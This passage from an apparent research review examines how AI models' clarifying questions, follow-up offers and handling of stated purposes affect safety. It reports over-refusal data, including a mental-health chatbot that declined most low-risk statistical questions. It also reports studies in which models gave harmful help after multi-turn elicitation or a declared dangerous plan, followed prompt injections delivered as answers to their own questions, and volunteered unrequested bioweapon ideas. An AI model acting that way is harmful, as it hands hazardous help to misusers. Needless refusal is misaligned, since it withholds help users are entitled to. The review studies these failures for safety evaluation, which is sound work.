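| One that makes the model more cautious | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| One that makes the model sort better | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |

Both new prompts stop the same number of harmful requests, but the cautious one does so by turning away almost twice as many honest users as before. Counting only harmful requests would not show this increase.

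### What the prompts changed

System prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. Average c was 0.302 under "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under "answer" prompts, and all 13 models had a lower c under "refuse" prompts. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily. Average c was 0.506 for vague prompts, 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback.

Discriminability changed much less. It averaged 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 at the three levels of clarity, with no significant difference. It was highest under "answer" prompts, at 2.46, and significantly lower under "clarify" prompts, at 2.28, and "evidence" prompts, at 2.25. Most other differences between kinds of prompt were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model. A model that refuses 5 per cent of safe requests would refuse about 79 per cent of unsafe ones at the "answer" value and 74 per cent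 at the "clarify" value.

The choice of model mattered far more than the system prompt. Average discriminability ranged from 0.98, for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, to 4.08, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who wants better sorting should therefore look for a better model before rewriting the prompt.

The prompts did change what kinds of reply the models gave. For each kind of reply, Gupta and Tanwisuth compared its frequency under the prompts meant to encourage it with its frequency under all the others:

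| Kind of reply | Under other prompts | Under prompts encouraging it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Safe help | 2.77% | 6.75% |
| Deference to higher-ranking instructions | 1.32% | 9.12% |
| Treating outside text as data | 0.23% | 0.96% |

Clarification rose by 15 percentage points, the largest increase in the table. A developer can evidently make models ask more often by telling them to. This matters because Su and Cardie's models rarely asked, even though most could recognise an ambiguous question.

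The 32.3 per cent in the table isn't directly comparable with the 5 per cent or less in Su and Cardie's tests, because the two studies measured different things. About three-quarters of the requests to the open models came from IHEval, and conflicting instructions may prompt questions that a factual query wouldn't. Some of the other prompts also told models to ask, including all three "refuse" prompts with a fallback, which included asking a question when the user's intent was unclear. This overlap probably narrows the measured difference between "clarify" prompts and the rest.

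### Did asking make the models worse at sorting?

The lower discriminability under "clarify" prompts may come from the scoring. Only a refusal counted as a hit, so a clarifying question about an unsafe request counted as a miss, the same as an answer, even if the model would have refused once the user replied.

A small shift from refusing to asking would be enough to explain the measured d′ gap of 0.18 between "answer" and "clarify" prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of unsafe requests and 5 per cent of safe ones, for a d′ of 2.49. When told to clarify, it asks a question in response to 6 of every 100 unsafe requests, all of which it used to refuse, and changes nothing else. Its hit rate falls to 74 per cent and its d′ to 2.29, a drop of 0.20. The model would also appear less ready to refuse, although it hasn't yet helped with any of those 6 requests.

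The scoring can also make a model that asks questions look better than it is. If the model used to refuse a safe request and now asks a question, that no longer counts as a false alarm, although the user still has no answer. The net effect depends on which requests the model asks about, and the overall clarification rates don't separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that their measure describes refusals and doesn't directly test whether a model recognises danger. The result is therefore weak evidence that a "clarify" prompt makes a model worse at recognising danger. It does show that the prompt didn't help models separate safe requests from unsafe ones before the user replies, so any improvement would have to come from what the model does with the reply.

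The larger finding, that prompts change criterion more than discriminability, is more robust. It held across all 13 models, across the ten that saw every request, and across all 13 when the analysis was limited to 28 requests they had in common. In each analysis, the kind of prompt explained a several times larger share of the remaining variation in criterion than in discriminability.

The figures for individual frontier models are much less certain. Each model was tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests used to measure refusals, and only eight of the 28 requests common to all three were unsafe. Under a single prompt, a different response to one of those eight would change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's 4.08 and Claude Opus 5.5's 2.88 could therefore partly reflect the small sample. The three frontier models together produced less than 0.5% of the 2.4 million responses,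 so the overall rates of each kind of reply mainly describe smaller open models.

Some of the "clarify" prompts told GPT-6 Astra to do what OpenAI forbids. One instructed it to ask a clarifying question when the user's intent was ambiguous and the ambiguity affected whether to answer, refuse or redirect. A model that followed OpenAI's root rule would ignore that instruction. The published averages combine all the models, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra ignored it.

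### Questions without a leak score

A higher clarification rate would be good if the questions were harmless, but nobody graded their content. Both "What are you working on?" and a question listing four hazardous options would have counted as clarification.

The judge couldn't have detected most leaks anyway, because it didn't see the user's request. The same question about the left panel reveals nothing new if the user has already mentioned that panel, but gives away a move if the user has mentioned only the box.

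A response labelled as clarification may also contain everything the user wanted, because a reply can answer first and ask afterwards. A human rater checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the automated judge on 72, including 14 of the 15 that the rater had labelled as clarification. But one of those 15 gave instructions for hanging a picture before asking about the wall and the frame. The judge similarly mislabelled two other substantive answers as clarification.

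The wording of the prompts suggests which leaks are likely. One of the nine "clarify" prompts called for "one targeted question", which should help an honest user but also encourages the model to be specific. Others told the model to ask only when the missing information affected safety, which makes a coaching leak more likely. None of the nine told the model what to leave out of its question.

A follow-up study could reuse much of this design. The judge already recorded whether each response contained a clarifying question. A second judge, given both the request and the response, could record whether the question named an option the user hadn't mentioned, confirmed a guess, or indicated which stated purpose would get the model to comply. Researchers could then add a ninth kind of prompt, telling the model to ask without mentioning anything the user hadn't, and test whether it reduced leaks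 while keeping the questions useful.

### Listing every reading instead

Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning to train models to list every reading of a request with its answer. The training data paired each ambiguous request with several valid answers, and the reward depended on how well the model's list matched them, so a model that gave only one reading lost credit. They tested the method on conversational questions and on requests to turn plain English into database queries. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the alternatives they were compared with, and human reviewers found that the stated readings generally matched their answers.

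This method suits harmless ambiguity very well. Someone who asks about "the Giants" can find the right team in a short list without explaining anything. It also avoids a coaching leak, because the model never asks for a purpose and so never hints that giving one would help.

For a hazardous request, a complete list is the most revealing reply. For the puzzle box, it would include the owner's, the restorer's and the thief's interpretations, with the solution beside at least one of them. The reward makes this worse because it increases as the reply covers more of the valid answers.

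Leaving out the dangerous answers doesn't fully solve the problem. If the model lists four readings, answers three and declines the fourth, the refusal shows which one it treats as sensitive, much as the agency's tenth reply did. To avoid this, the model would have to omit the reading too, and do so whenever a request touched on that subject, whether or not the user meant that reading.

OpenAI's Rochester example suggests a less revealing compromise. The model answers the most likely reading, states its assumption, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester, without naming the other cities. On a sensitive subject, an assistant could likewise answer a safe reading and let the user supply any other. An honest user who meant something else would have to send another message, but the assistant wouldn't give misusers a list of alternatives to choose from.

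## What happens after the user explains: tests over several turns

A clarifying question is useful only if the assistant can respond sensibly to the answer. It usually can't check the answer, and *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that identical wording can't by itself reveal a difference in hidden intent. Researchers have measured how models behave after a user states a purpose. Models become much more useful when honest users explain themselves, but when people announce a dangerous plan, models often refuse at first and then help with it a message later.

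### Honest users who explain themselves

*Useless but Safe?* introduces CarryOnBench, a set of simulated conversations with users whose purpose is harmless but whose first request looks harmful. In the puzzle-box shop, such a user might ask how to get into his neighbour's box, then explain that the neighbour wants him to mend it. The researchers took 398 requests from an existing safety test and gave each a harmless purpose based on contexts that human annotators had reviewed.

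After the model's first reply, the simulated user sends between one and five follow-ups. There are seven kinds, and the researchers compared the usefulness of the reply to each kind with the model's average:

| Follow-up | What the user does | Usefulness of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Explains the purpose without repeating the request | +16.4 points |
| Re-asking | Repeats the request with the purpose made clear | +14.9 |
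| Change of angle | Asks about a related subject that serves the same purpose | +8.6 |
| Pushback or rephrasing | Objects to the refusal, or repeats the request in other words | −7.1 for the two together |
| Delay | Says something like "Hmm, let me think" | −14.9 |
| Acknowledgement | Says something like "I see" | −16.1 |

Usefulness here means the share of checklist items that the model covers. Each checklist has about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose, and the researchers removed any that could help someone with a harmful purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the replies against the list. GPT-5.2 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. Each conversation received the score of its most harmful reply.

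The researchers ran 5,970 conversations with each of 14 models. The first replies covered between 10.5 and 37.6 per cent of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user stated the purpose in the first request, a single reply covered about 25 to 72 per cent, so the models had withheld information they had because they misread the user. Coverage reached 37.0 to 75.2 per cent in conversations where the user explained at some point, and 15.3 to 49.6 per cent where the user never did. Each explanation added about 10 points, after allowing for how useful the first reply was and how long the conversation lasted.

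Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist over a conversation in which the user gave explanations than in a single reply to a user who stated the purpose at the start. This may be partly because a conversation gives the model several chances to cover the checklist.

Users who objected or rephrased got replies that were less useful than average but no less harmful. The researchers suggest that models also grow more cautious when a user merely pauses or says "I see", but a simpler explanation is that such messages contain no request, so the model has little to add.

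### What the explanations cost in safety

The researchers say that explaining reduces safety only minimally, and the averages support this. The average harm score of a reply rose from 1.72 at the start to 2.56 in conversations with explanations and 2.01 in those without, all well below 4. A justification raised the score of the next reply by 0.32, compared with 0.84 for re-asking, so users did best when they explained their purpose without re-asking.

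Counting the conversations that contained at least one harmful reply gives a less reassuring result. These are six of the 14 models:

| Model | Usefulness, first reply | Usefulness, with explanations | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
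| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6% | 66.3% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

The increase ranged from 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. "Minimal" is a fair description of the Claude Haiku 4.5 result but plainly wrong for Qwen3-Next-80B. Helpfulness alone doesn't explain the harmful replies, since GPT-5 mini was almost as useful as Qwen3-Next-80B and produced them in fewer than half as many conversations.

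Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended with about the same harm scores as those in which the model helped from the start. The models were most cautious at first with requests about hate speech and crime. After users explained themselves, replies to these requests showed the largest increases in both usefulness and harm.

These figures may overstate the harm. A longer conversation has more chances to include one bad reply. The grader's instructions also have no separate place for the user's harmless purpose, so the grader may have marked down replies that were right for that user.

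A misuser could exploit this increase, though. A model's replies depend on the text it receives, so someone who typed the same explanations falsely would get the same replies. The figures therefore suggest that a made-up purpose would raise the chance of getting at least one harmful reply from GPT-5.4 from about 1 in 23 to more than 1 in 5, although the researchers don't use them this way. A real misuser would also steer the later messages towards the hazardous detail, which these simulated users never did.

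Explaining seems to matter most when the opening request looks harmful. In Uppaal and colleagues' sets of matched prompts, the middle version was only ambiguous, and stating a benign purpose made little difference. When a model answered both the ambiguous and benign versions safely, its reply to the benign one was only 0.04 more useful on a scale from 0 to 1. Models mostly answer ambiguous requests anyway, so asking about purpose helps less with them.

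### People who declare a dangerous plan

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested what happens when the stated purpose is a reason for caution. Their simulated user describes a serious illness, such as a worsening wound infection, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. The user then sends two more messages that pursue the same plan from different angles, and never drops the plan, sees a doctor or gets better.

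Two physicians reviewed all 500 scenarios, which cover ten kinds of illness. Eight models answered every scenario, producing 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. Every model received the same user messages, regardless of its replies.

Jamil and Schmitt count a reply as unsafe if it gives practical help with the declared plan, even alongside a warning. Such help includes confirming a drug, giving a dose or explaining how to obtain the drug. They call a reply "leaky" if it reveals relevant information about medication without giving practical help, and they don't count leaky replies as unsafe in their main results. GPT-4o labelled the replies.

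| Model | Unsafe first reply | Unsafe reply to first follow-up | Safe start, later unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 81.9% |
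| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 96.2% |
| All models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 61.4% |

The unsafe rate more than doubled at the first follow-up, then fell to 53.1 per cent at the second. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 later became unsafe, nearly nine in ten of them at the first follow-up. Some models became cautious again, but by then the user had the information.

A model's first reply predicted its later behaviour fairly well but not reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first replies were safer than GPT-5.4 Mini's, but it went on to give unsafe replies in almost every conversation.

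After a safe start, the unsafe rate at the first follow-up ranged from 21.5 to 79.9 per cent depending on the kind of follow-up. It was lower for openly practical requests than for requests that sounded like a wish to learn. These comparisons are descriptive, because Jamil and Schmitt did not assign the kinds of follow-up at random. Uppaal and colleagues' models were likewise less consistently safe when explaining than when planning.

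The overall result looks sound. The physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o matched their agreed verdict on 94.3 per cent of replies. GPT-4o was slightly too lenient. It judged that 54.7 per cent of these conversations that started safely later became unsafe, while the physicians put the figure at 60.1 per cent. However, Jamil and Schmitt added no system prompt and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so a deployed assistant might do better.

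The test also lacks a comparison group of users who send the same follow-ups without declaring a plan. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which uses conversations about images, has a design that could supply one. It pairs conversations that have the same later questions but different openings, one with a harmful aim and the other with a harmless request. A model should redirect the user after the harmful opening and answer the later questions after the harmless one. The same comparison in medicine would show whether models give a declared plan any weight.

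OpenAI's rule about the spherical bomb covers this situation in principle, but TAF-MED suggests that models often don't carry a declared plan forward from one message to the next, at least in medicine.

### A harmful aim spread over several messages

Some misusers never state their purpose and instead draw out harmful help over several messages, which is called multi-turn elicitation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) measured how much this gains them in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. Their test set, HarmAmp, contains 432 harmful scenarios and 446 harmless ones. A harmful scenario qualified only if a model could help substantially more than a web search, the result would be usable, and the work naturally divided into at least three stages.

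For 132 held-out harmful scenarios, the researchers compared a single request for the whole aim with a conversation. In the conversation, a language model played the misuser, following a plan of about four steps and adapting each message to the previous replies. They also tested a remedy called TrajSafe. The table shows how often each model produced a harmful reply:

| Model | Whole aim in one request | Spread over a conversation | Conversation with TrajSafe |
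|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 0.76% |

GPT-5 mini went from no failures on single requests to 19 out of 132 in conversations, and the increase was far larger for the two smaller models. Some increase was likely because a conversation contains more replies than a single request, but testing only single requests would have missed most of the risk.

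TrajSafe is a small model that reads the conversation and can instruct the assistant before each reply. It can let the assistant answer normally, have it ask a question, limit what it says, steer it towards a safer goal or make it refuse. Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe by having it try different interventions at the same point in a conversation and rewarding those that led to little harm with few interruptions.

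TrajSafe reduced harm to roughly the level seen with a single request, while raising over-refusal by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. With the best alternative for Llama, a guardrail that separately checks for harmful requests, 29.55 per cent of the harmful conversations still succeeded and the assistant refused 55.48 per cent of the harmless ones. TrajSafe made each turn about a third slower. On scenarios from an independent test set, it reduced Llama's harm rate from 73.08 to 15.38 per cent.

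In three of TrajSafe's eleven interventions, the assistant asks what the request means, whether the user has permission, or where the conversation is heading. Guo and colleagues report that TrajSafe used questions and redirection more than refusal when it intervened against misusers, but their results don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the other interventions.

The reward also affects what a question reveals. In a harmless conversation, TrajSafe receives the full reward of 1 if it never intervenes. One intervention in five turns cuts the reward to 0.62, even if no harm results. TrajSafe therefore learns to ask questions mainly when a user seems suspicious. With Llama, it intervened on about 40 per cent of turns in harmful conversations and 5 per cent in harmless ones.

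That saves honest users trouble, but a misuser who is questioned can infer that the request looked suspicious and revise it. The archive clerk made the same mistake by questioning only visitors whose papers existed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to TrajSafe and leave that problem for future work.

### Why the results differ

The three tests put different people in the user's place and judge the replies by different standards:

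| Test | Simulated user | What the user declares | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarryOnBench | An honest person the model has misread | A harmless purpose | Content that breaks a usage policy |
| TAF-MED | An ill person avoiding a doctor | A dangerous plan | Practical help with that plan |
| HarmAmp | A misuser working in stages | No purpose the test treats as legitimate | A harmful reply at any stage |

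Every explanation in CarryOnBench is true, so a model should believe it. In TAF-MED, a model should not treat any follow-up as a fresh question, because they all serve the user's declared plan. A model that took each new message at face value would therefore recover well in CarryOnBench and fail in TAF-MED. GPT-5.4 became roughly twice as useful after explanations in CarryOnBench, and it later responded unsafely in two-thirds of the TAF-MED conversations it had started safely. Both results are consistent with a tendency to go along with the latest message, although neither test can show that this tendency is the cause.

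CarryOnBench and TAF-MED also judge harm by different standards. CarryOnBench's grader can give a low harm score to general information that breaks no policy. Under TAF-MED's rules, the same information is unsafe if it confirms a treatment for someone who has just said they plan to use it. The gap between their harm rates is therefore weak evidence about whether medicine is riskier than other subjects.

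A stated plan to do something dangerous is also much better evidence of a user's intent than a stated harmless purpose, because people have an obvious reason to invent a harmless purpose and hardly any reason to invent a dangerous one. Together, the tests suggest that models respond readily to claims of a harmless purpose but fail to keep taking a stated dangerous plan into account as the conversation continues.

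It is a serious weakness if an assistant asks what a request is for, gets an honest and alarming answer, and no longer takes it into account by the next message. Before developers train assistants to ask more often, they should check that the answers still affect replies several messages later.

### How a question can spoil the answer

A stated purpose is evidence of honesty only if honest users are more likely than misusers to state it. In the earlier puzzle-box example, 950 owners and 50 thieves ask the shop's assistant for the solution. Owners usually ask because they have lost the leaflet, and 570 of the 950 mention this without prompting, while only 10 of the thieves think to say it. Among the 580 people who mention a lost leaflet, 1.7 per cent are thieves, compared with 5 per cent of everyone who asks, so the remark is some evidence of honesty.

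Now the assistant starts asking everyone, "Have you lost the leaflet?" The 570 owners who have lost it still say yes, and the other owners truthfully say no. But 45 of the thieves now also say yes, because they have learned from the question what a good reason sounds like. Thieves make up 7.3 per cent of those who say yes, more than their share of the whole group. The numbers are invented, but they show how a coaching leak can both help a misuser and turn a useful sign of honesty into a slight sign of dishonesty, making every honest user who gives that reason less credible.

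This helps explain why researchers disagree about what to do with stated purposes. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. The model looks for signs of manipulation, considers both an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's aim, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Its warning signs include claims of professional authority and academic purposes. In CarryOnBench, however, an academic purpose could be the explanation that should reassure the model.

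Both approaches can be right for the users they assume. CarryOnBench includes no users who lie about their purpose, whereas Miah and colleagues trained their model on 4,000 attack conversations and about 3,000 harmless ones, a mixture in which a claimed purpose is much more likely to be a pretext. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, testers achieved an average of 14.5 per cent of their harmful objectives, compared with 74.9 per cent without the defence. The model still complied with 93.3 per cent of harmless but sensitive requests. Those requests don't test whether an honest user who has been refused can get help by explaining, so the defence's effect on CarryOnBench's users is unknown.

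An assistant can avoid much of this problem if no answer to its question would unlock anything restricted, as in OpenAI's example about the mayor's phone number. Guo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a parent asks for help reading a teenager's messages in secret. The assistant refuses but offers to discuss ordinary parental controls. The parent then claims to want exactly that, and the assistant explains the controls, which don't help with secret monitoring.

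### When the assistant has asked for the explanation

None of these tests isolates the effect of the assistant's question on what a misuser can obtain. CarryOnBench and TAF-MED send their follow-ups whether or not the model has asked anything, and HarmAmp mixes questions with other interventions. The tests show how models respond to explanations, but not whether an explanation is more persuasive when the model asked for it.

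One experiment isolates the effect of asking a clarifying question, though it concerns a different danger. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an assistant reads while working for an honest user. Its 728 scenarios cover tasks such as office work, travel and banking. In one version, the assistant has everything it needs and meets the hidden instructions in the data it looks up. In the other, the researchers removed one essential detail, so the assistant has to ask for it, and the answer contains both the detail and the hidden instructions.

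Asking a clarifying question made all ten models more vulnerable. The attack success rate rose from 1.8 to 34.0 per cent for o3, from 2.2 to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 11.1 to 63.1 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Sehwag and colleagues used further versions of the test to separate two possible causes. Being in the middle of clarifying a task had mixed effects, while receiving the attacker's instructions through the channel for answers consistently increased vulnerability. A filter that scanned incoming messages reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rate only to 27.0 per cent.

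The attacker here is a third party who tampers with the answer, and the attack succeeds if the assistant carries out an unauthorised action. The result therefore doesn't directly show whether a user could obtain hazardous knowledge by lying about a purpose. Still, it suggests that models are less cautious about text that arrives as the answer to their own question. If the same is true of stated purposes, a coaching question would both show the misuser what to claim and make the assistant more likely to believe it. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same false purpose in two conversations, once unprompted and once in answer to its question, and comparing what it reveals.

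## Follow-up offers and unrequested suggestions on self-harm, violence and biology

An assistant asks a clarifying question before it answers, when it lacks a detail it needs. Many replies end with a follow-up offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?", which invites the user to ask for more content. By then the assistant has already dealt with the request, so it doesn't need the user's reply to understand it.

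An offer can leak information just as a clarifying question can, because both name a next step. Suppose the novice baker asks an assistant for a basic bread recipe, and the assistant gives him one, then adds, "Would you like to know how to keep the oven humid for the first ten minutes?" Even if he says no, he has learned as much from the offer as from the experienced baker's question.

An offer also demands less of a misuser than a question about purpose, because they only have to say yes rather than think of a good story. An offer is the simplest kind of coaching leak, since the assistant has written the next request and indicated that it will comply. If every answer ends with another offer, someone who would soon have run out of questions can continue just by agreeing.

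Honest users benefit for the same reason. A person in distress may not know what to ask for, and an offer to help write a message to a friend could be the best part of the reply. As with the alternatives that accompany a refusal, the risk depends on what the assistant names in the offer and whether it would make the same offer to any user.

### Counting the offers

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) counted follow-up offers in a safety comparison between Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, and six general-purpose models. The counts come from 30 prompts written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online harm: ten on suicide and self-harm, ten on eating disorders and ten on substance use. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times per model, then tried again with a short sentence giving an innocent reason for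 asking. The methods section describes this sentence as a second message, sent after the model's first reply, but a table note describes it as an addition to the original prompt.

GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an offer only if the assistant explicitly invited the user to request more content, such as further examples, more steps, a longer version or another task. Its instructions excluded clarifying questions, questions about the user's feelings and check-ins on their wellbeing. A reply that ended by asking which of two named options the user meant would therefore have counted as having no offer, although it might leak as much as an offer would.

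These are the results for the prompts on suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Offers, prompt alone | Offers, with a reason | Harmful replies, prompt alone | Harmful replies, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.3% | 16.0% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 57.1% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 7.0% | 78.7% | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.3% | 92.4% | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 88.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
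| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 90.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 23.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

Giving an innocent reason for the request made offers much more common in every model except GPT-5.2. Stamatis and colleagues write that the rates rose across models, but GPT-5.2's fell on all three subjects, including from 91 to 64 per cent on eating disorders and from 92 to 69 per cent on substance use. Without a reason, GPT-5.2 made more offers than any other model, so the results with a reason would, on their own, wrongly suggest that OpenAI had sharply reduced such offers by GPT-5.2. Stamatis and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.2's rates fell when the other models' rose.

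When the user gave a reason, 88 per cent of GPT-5's replies contained an offer but only 13 per cent were harmful, so at least 75 per cent contained an offer and nothing that the judge considered harmful. A safety test that scores only the harm in each reply would pass all of these. GPT-5.1 did worse when given a reason, with offers in 90 per cent of its replies and harmful content in 54 per cent, so at least 44 per cent gave harmful content and also offered more.

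GPT-4o recorded only whether a reply contained an offer, so what the models offered is unknown. An offer to find a nearby support group and an offer to expand on something dangerous would count equally, so the high rate for GPT-5.2 could include many good offers. A useful next step would be to sort the offers by whether they named anything the user hadn't mentioned, since the user would learn that name even if the model then refused to deliver what it had offered. Researchers could then accept each offer to see what the model provides.

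The thousand replies also come from only ten prompts, so they show how consistently a model handles those ten, not how it would handle others. A single prompt that always produces an offer adds ten percentage points to the rate. The significance tests treat all thousand replies as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Four of the six authors disclose that they work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth discloses that the company helped fund their research. The prompts and most of the definitions came from CCDH, and the company has no obvious stake in how GPT-5.1 compares with GPT-5.2, so the conflict of interest matters most for the comparison with Ash. The researchers tested every model without a system prompt or the safeguards of a finished product. That is a fair way to compare models, but ChatGPT users may have seen different rates.

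Ash's low rates may also come partly from a general reluctance to answer. Another of the paper's tests used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. Ash answered directly 11 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 68 per cent for the three GPT models. On the lowest-risk questions, mostly about national statistics, Ash answered directly about 5 per cent of the time, while the GPT models always did. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 to 100 for the GPT models.

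The paper's example of an indirect reply to a statistical question is a question about why the user raised the subject. This is a good way to reach someone who is struggling, but a student writing an essay still doesn't get the number. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low directness could reflect careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance, and suggest that clinicians grade the replies to find out which.

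Every model gave safe replies to nearly all the requests in the remaining two benchmarks. One consists of plainly unsafe requests, and the other of attempts to obtain self-harm information over several messages. A model can therefore pass two established safety tests and still make an offer in nine out of ten replies. The researchers also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, but they checked whether people at risk received crisis resources, not what Ash offered to do next.

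GPT-5.2 was the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, and OpenAI has since released several others, including GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for them, and because GPT-5.2's reversal is unexplained, it would be unwise to guess their results from those of earlier models.

### How clinicians ask about suicide

Clinicians also have to ask about suicide, where a careless question could do harm. When they use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common screening tool, they ask whether a person has wished to be dead and whether the person has had thoughts of killing themselves. If the person has had such thoughts, the clinician asks whether they have been thinking about how they might do it. This question doesn't name a method, so any method that comes up comes from the person. A later question about past attempts and preparations does name examples.

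People have long worried that even asking directly about suicide might plant the idea. In a 2005 randomised trial by Gould and colleagues, more than 2,000 American high-school students filled in a survey that either did or didn't include questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had received the questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. These studies are good evidence for asking about suicide directly, but they weren't designed to test whether listing methods is safe.

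Guidance on public communication is stricter about methods. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe explicitly how someone died, because vulnerable readers may imitate it. A chatbot talks to one person at a time but can't see who that person is, so it has at least as much reason for care as a newspaper. An assistant that followed both clinical practice and this guidance would ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide, but would never name a method first.

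Screening questions also avoid the worst form of coaching, because no answer gets the person information about methods. The answers are used to judge how urgently the person needs help. A patient who fears being hospitalized may still learn which answers to avoid. This is a different kind of coaching leak and a real problem for clinicians.

Language models may need detailed instructions to follow this practice. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social-media posts, most from people describing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The models received each post alone, with a label describing its content, with a protocol developed with clinicians, or with both. The protocol covered how to acknowledge what the person had said, check their immediate safety and connect them with support.

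The protocol consistently reduced both refusals and risky replies. Labelling the person as at risk, without the protocol, made models engage more, but it didn't reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. With neither the protocol nor the label, between 18 and 64 per cent of replies to the largest set of posts had at least one problem, depending on the model. The most common problem was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

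The protocol changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the safety questions. It also can't show whether those questions leaked anything, because GPT-5-nano scored the replies only for inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. None of these covers naming a method. A reply could score well on attention because it asked a specific question where a clinician would have asked an open one.

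Both users and professionals seem to favour asking over refusing. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, example refusals received average ratings of 4.07 from the professionals and 3.64 from the users. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings probably understate how often a refusal is acceptable. Participants recommended, among other things, that an assistant work out the user's intent in stages, together with the user. An open question is the natural way to begin.

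### Suggestions nobody asked for

An assistant can also include a next step in its answer without asking a question or making an offer. The best-known account comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot for its maker when it gave him a plan for a biological attack. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that he said the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" and that he was so shaken he went for a walk.

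Relman had spent years thinking about biological threats, and the chatbot still raised points he hadn't considered. This is the most serious kind of naming leak. It can cause harm even when the user doesn't know what to look for, and someone who checks only whether the reply answers the request would miss the additions. OpenAI's safe-completion policy treats supplying ideas as a kind of unsafe help, so a grader applying it should mark down such a reply even if it contains no instructions.

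This is one person's account, and outsiders can't check it. A confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the company, and he asked the newspaper to withhold the details. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests but that they were insufficient.

Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, some of them publicly available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that these didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm and that they were constantly improving their systems. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. OpenAI said that one of the ChatGPT examples did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act. She also said that Anthropic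 accepts some over-refusal in biology to be cautious. Because Relman's chatbot is unidentified, none of the companies directly addressed his account.

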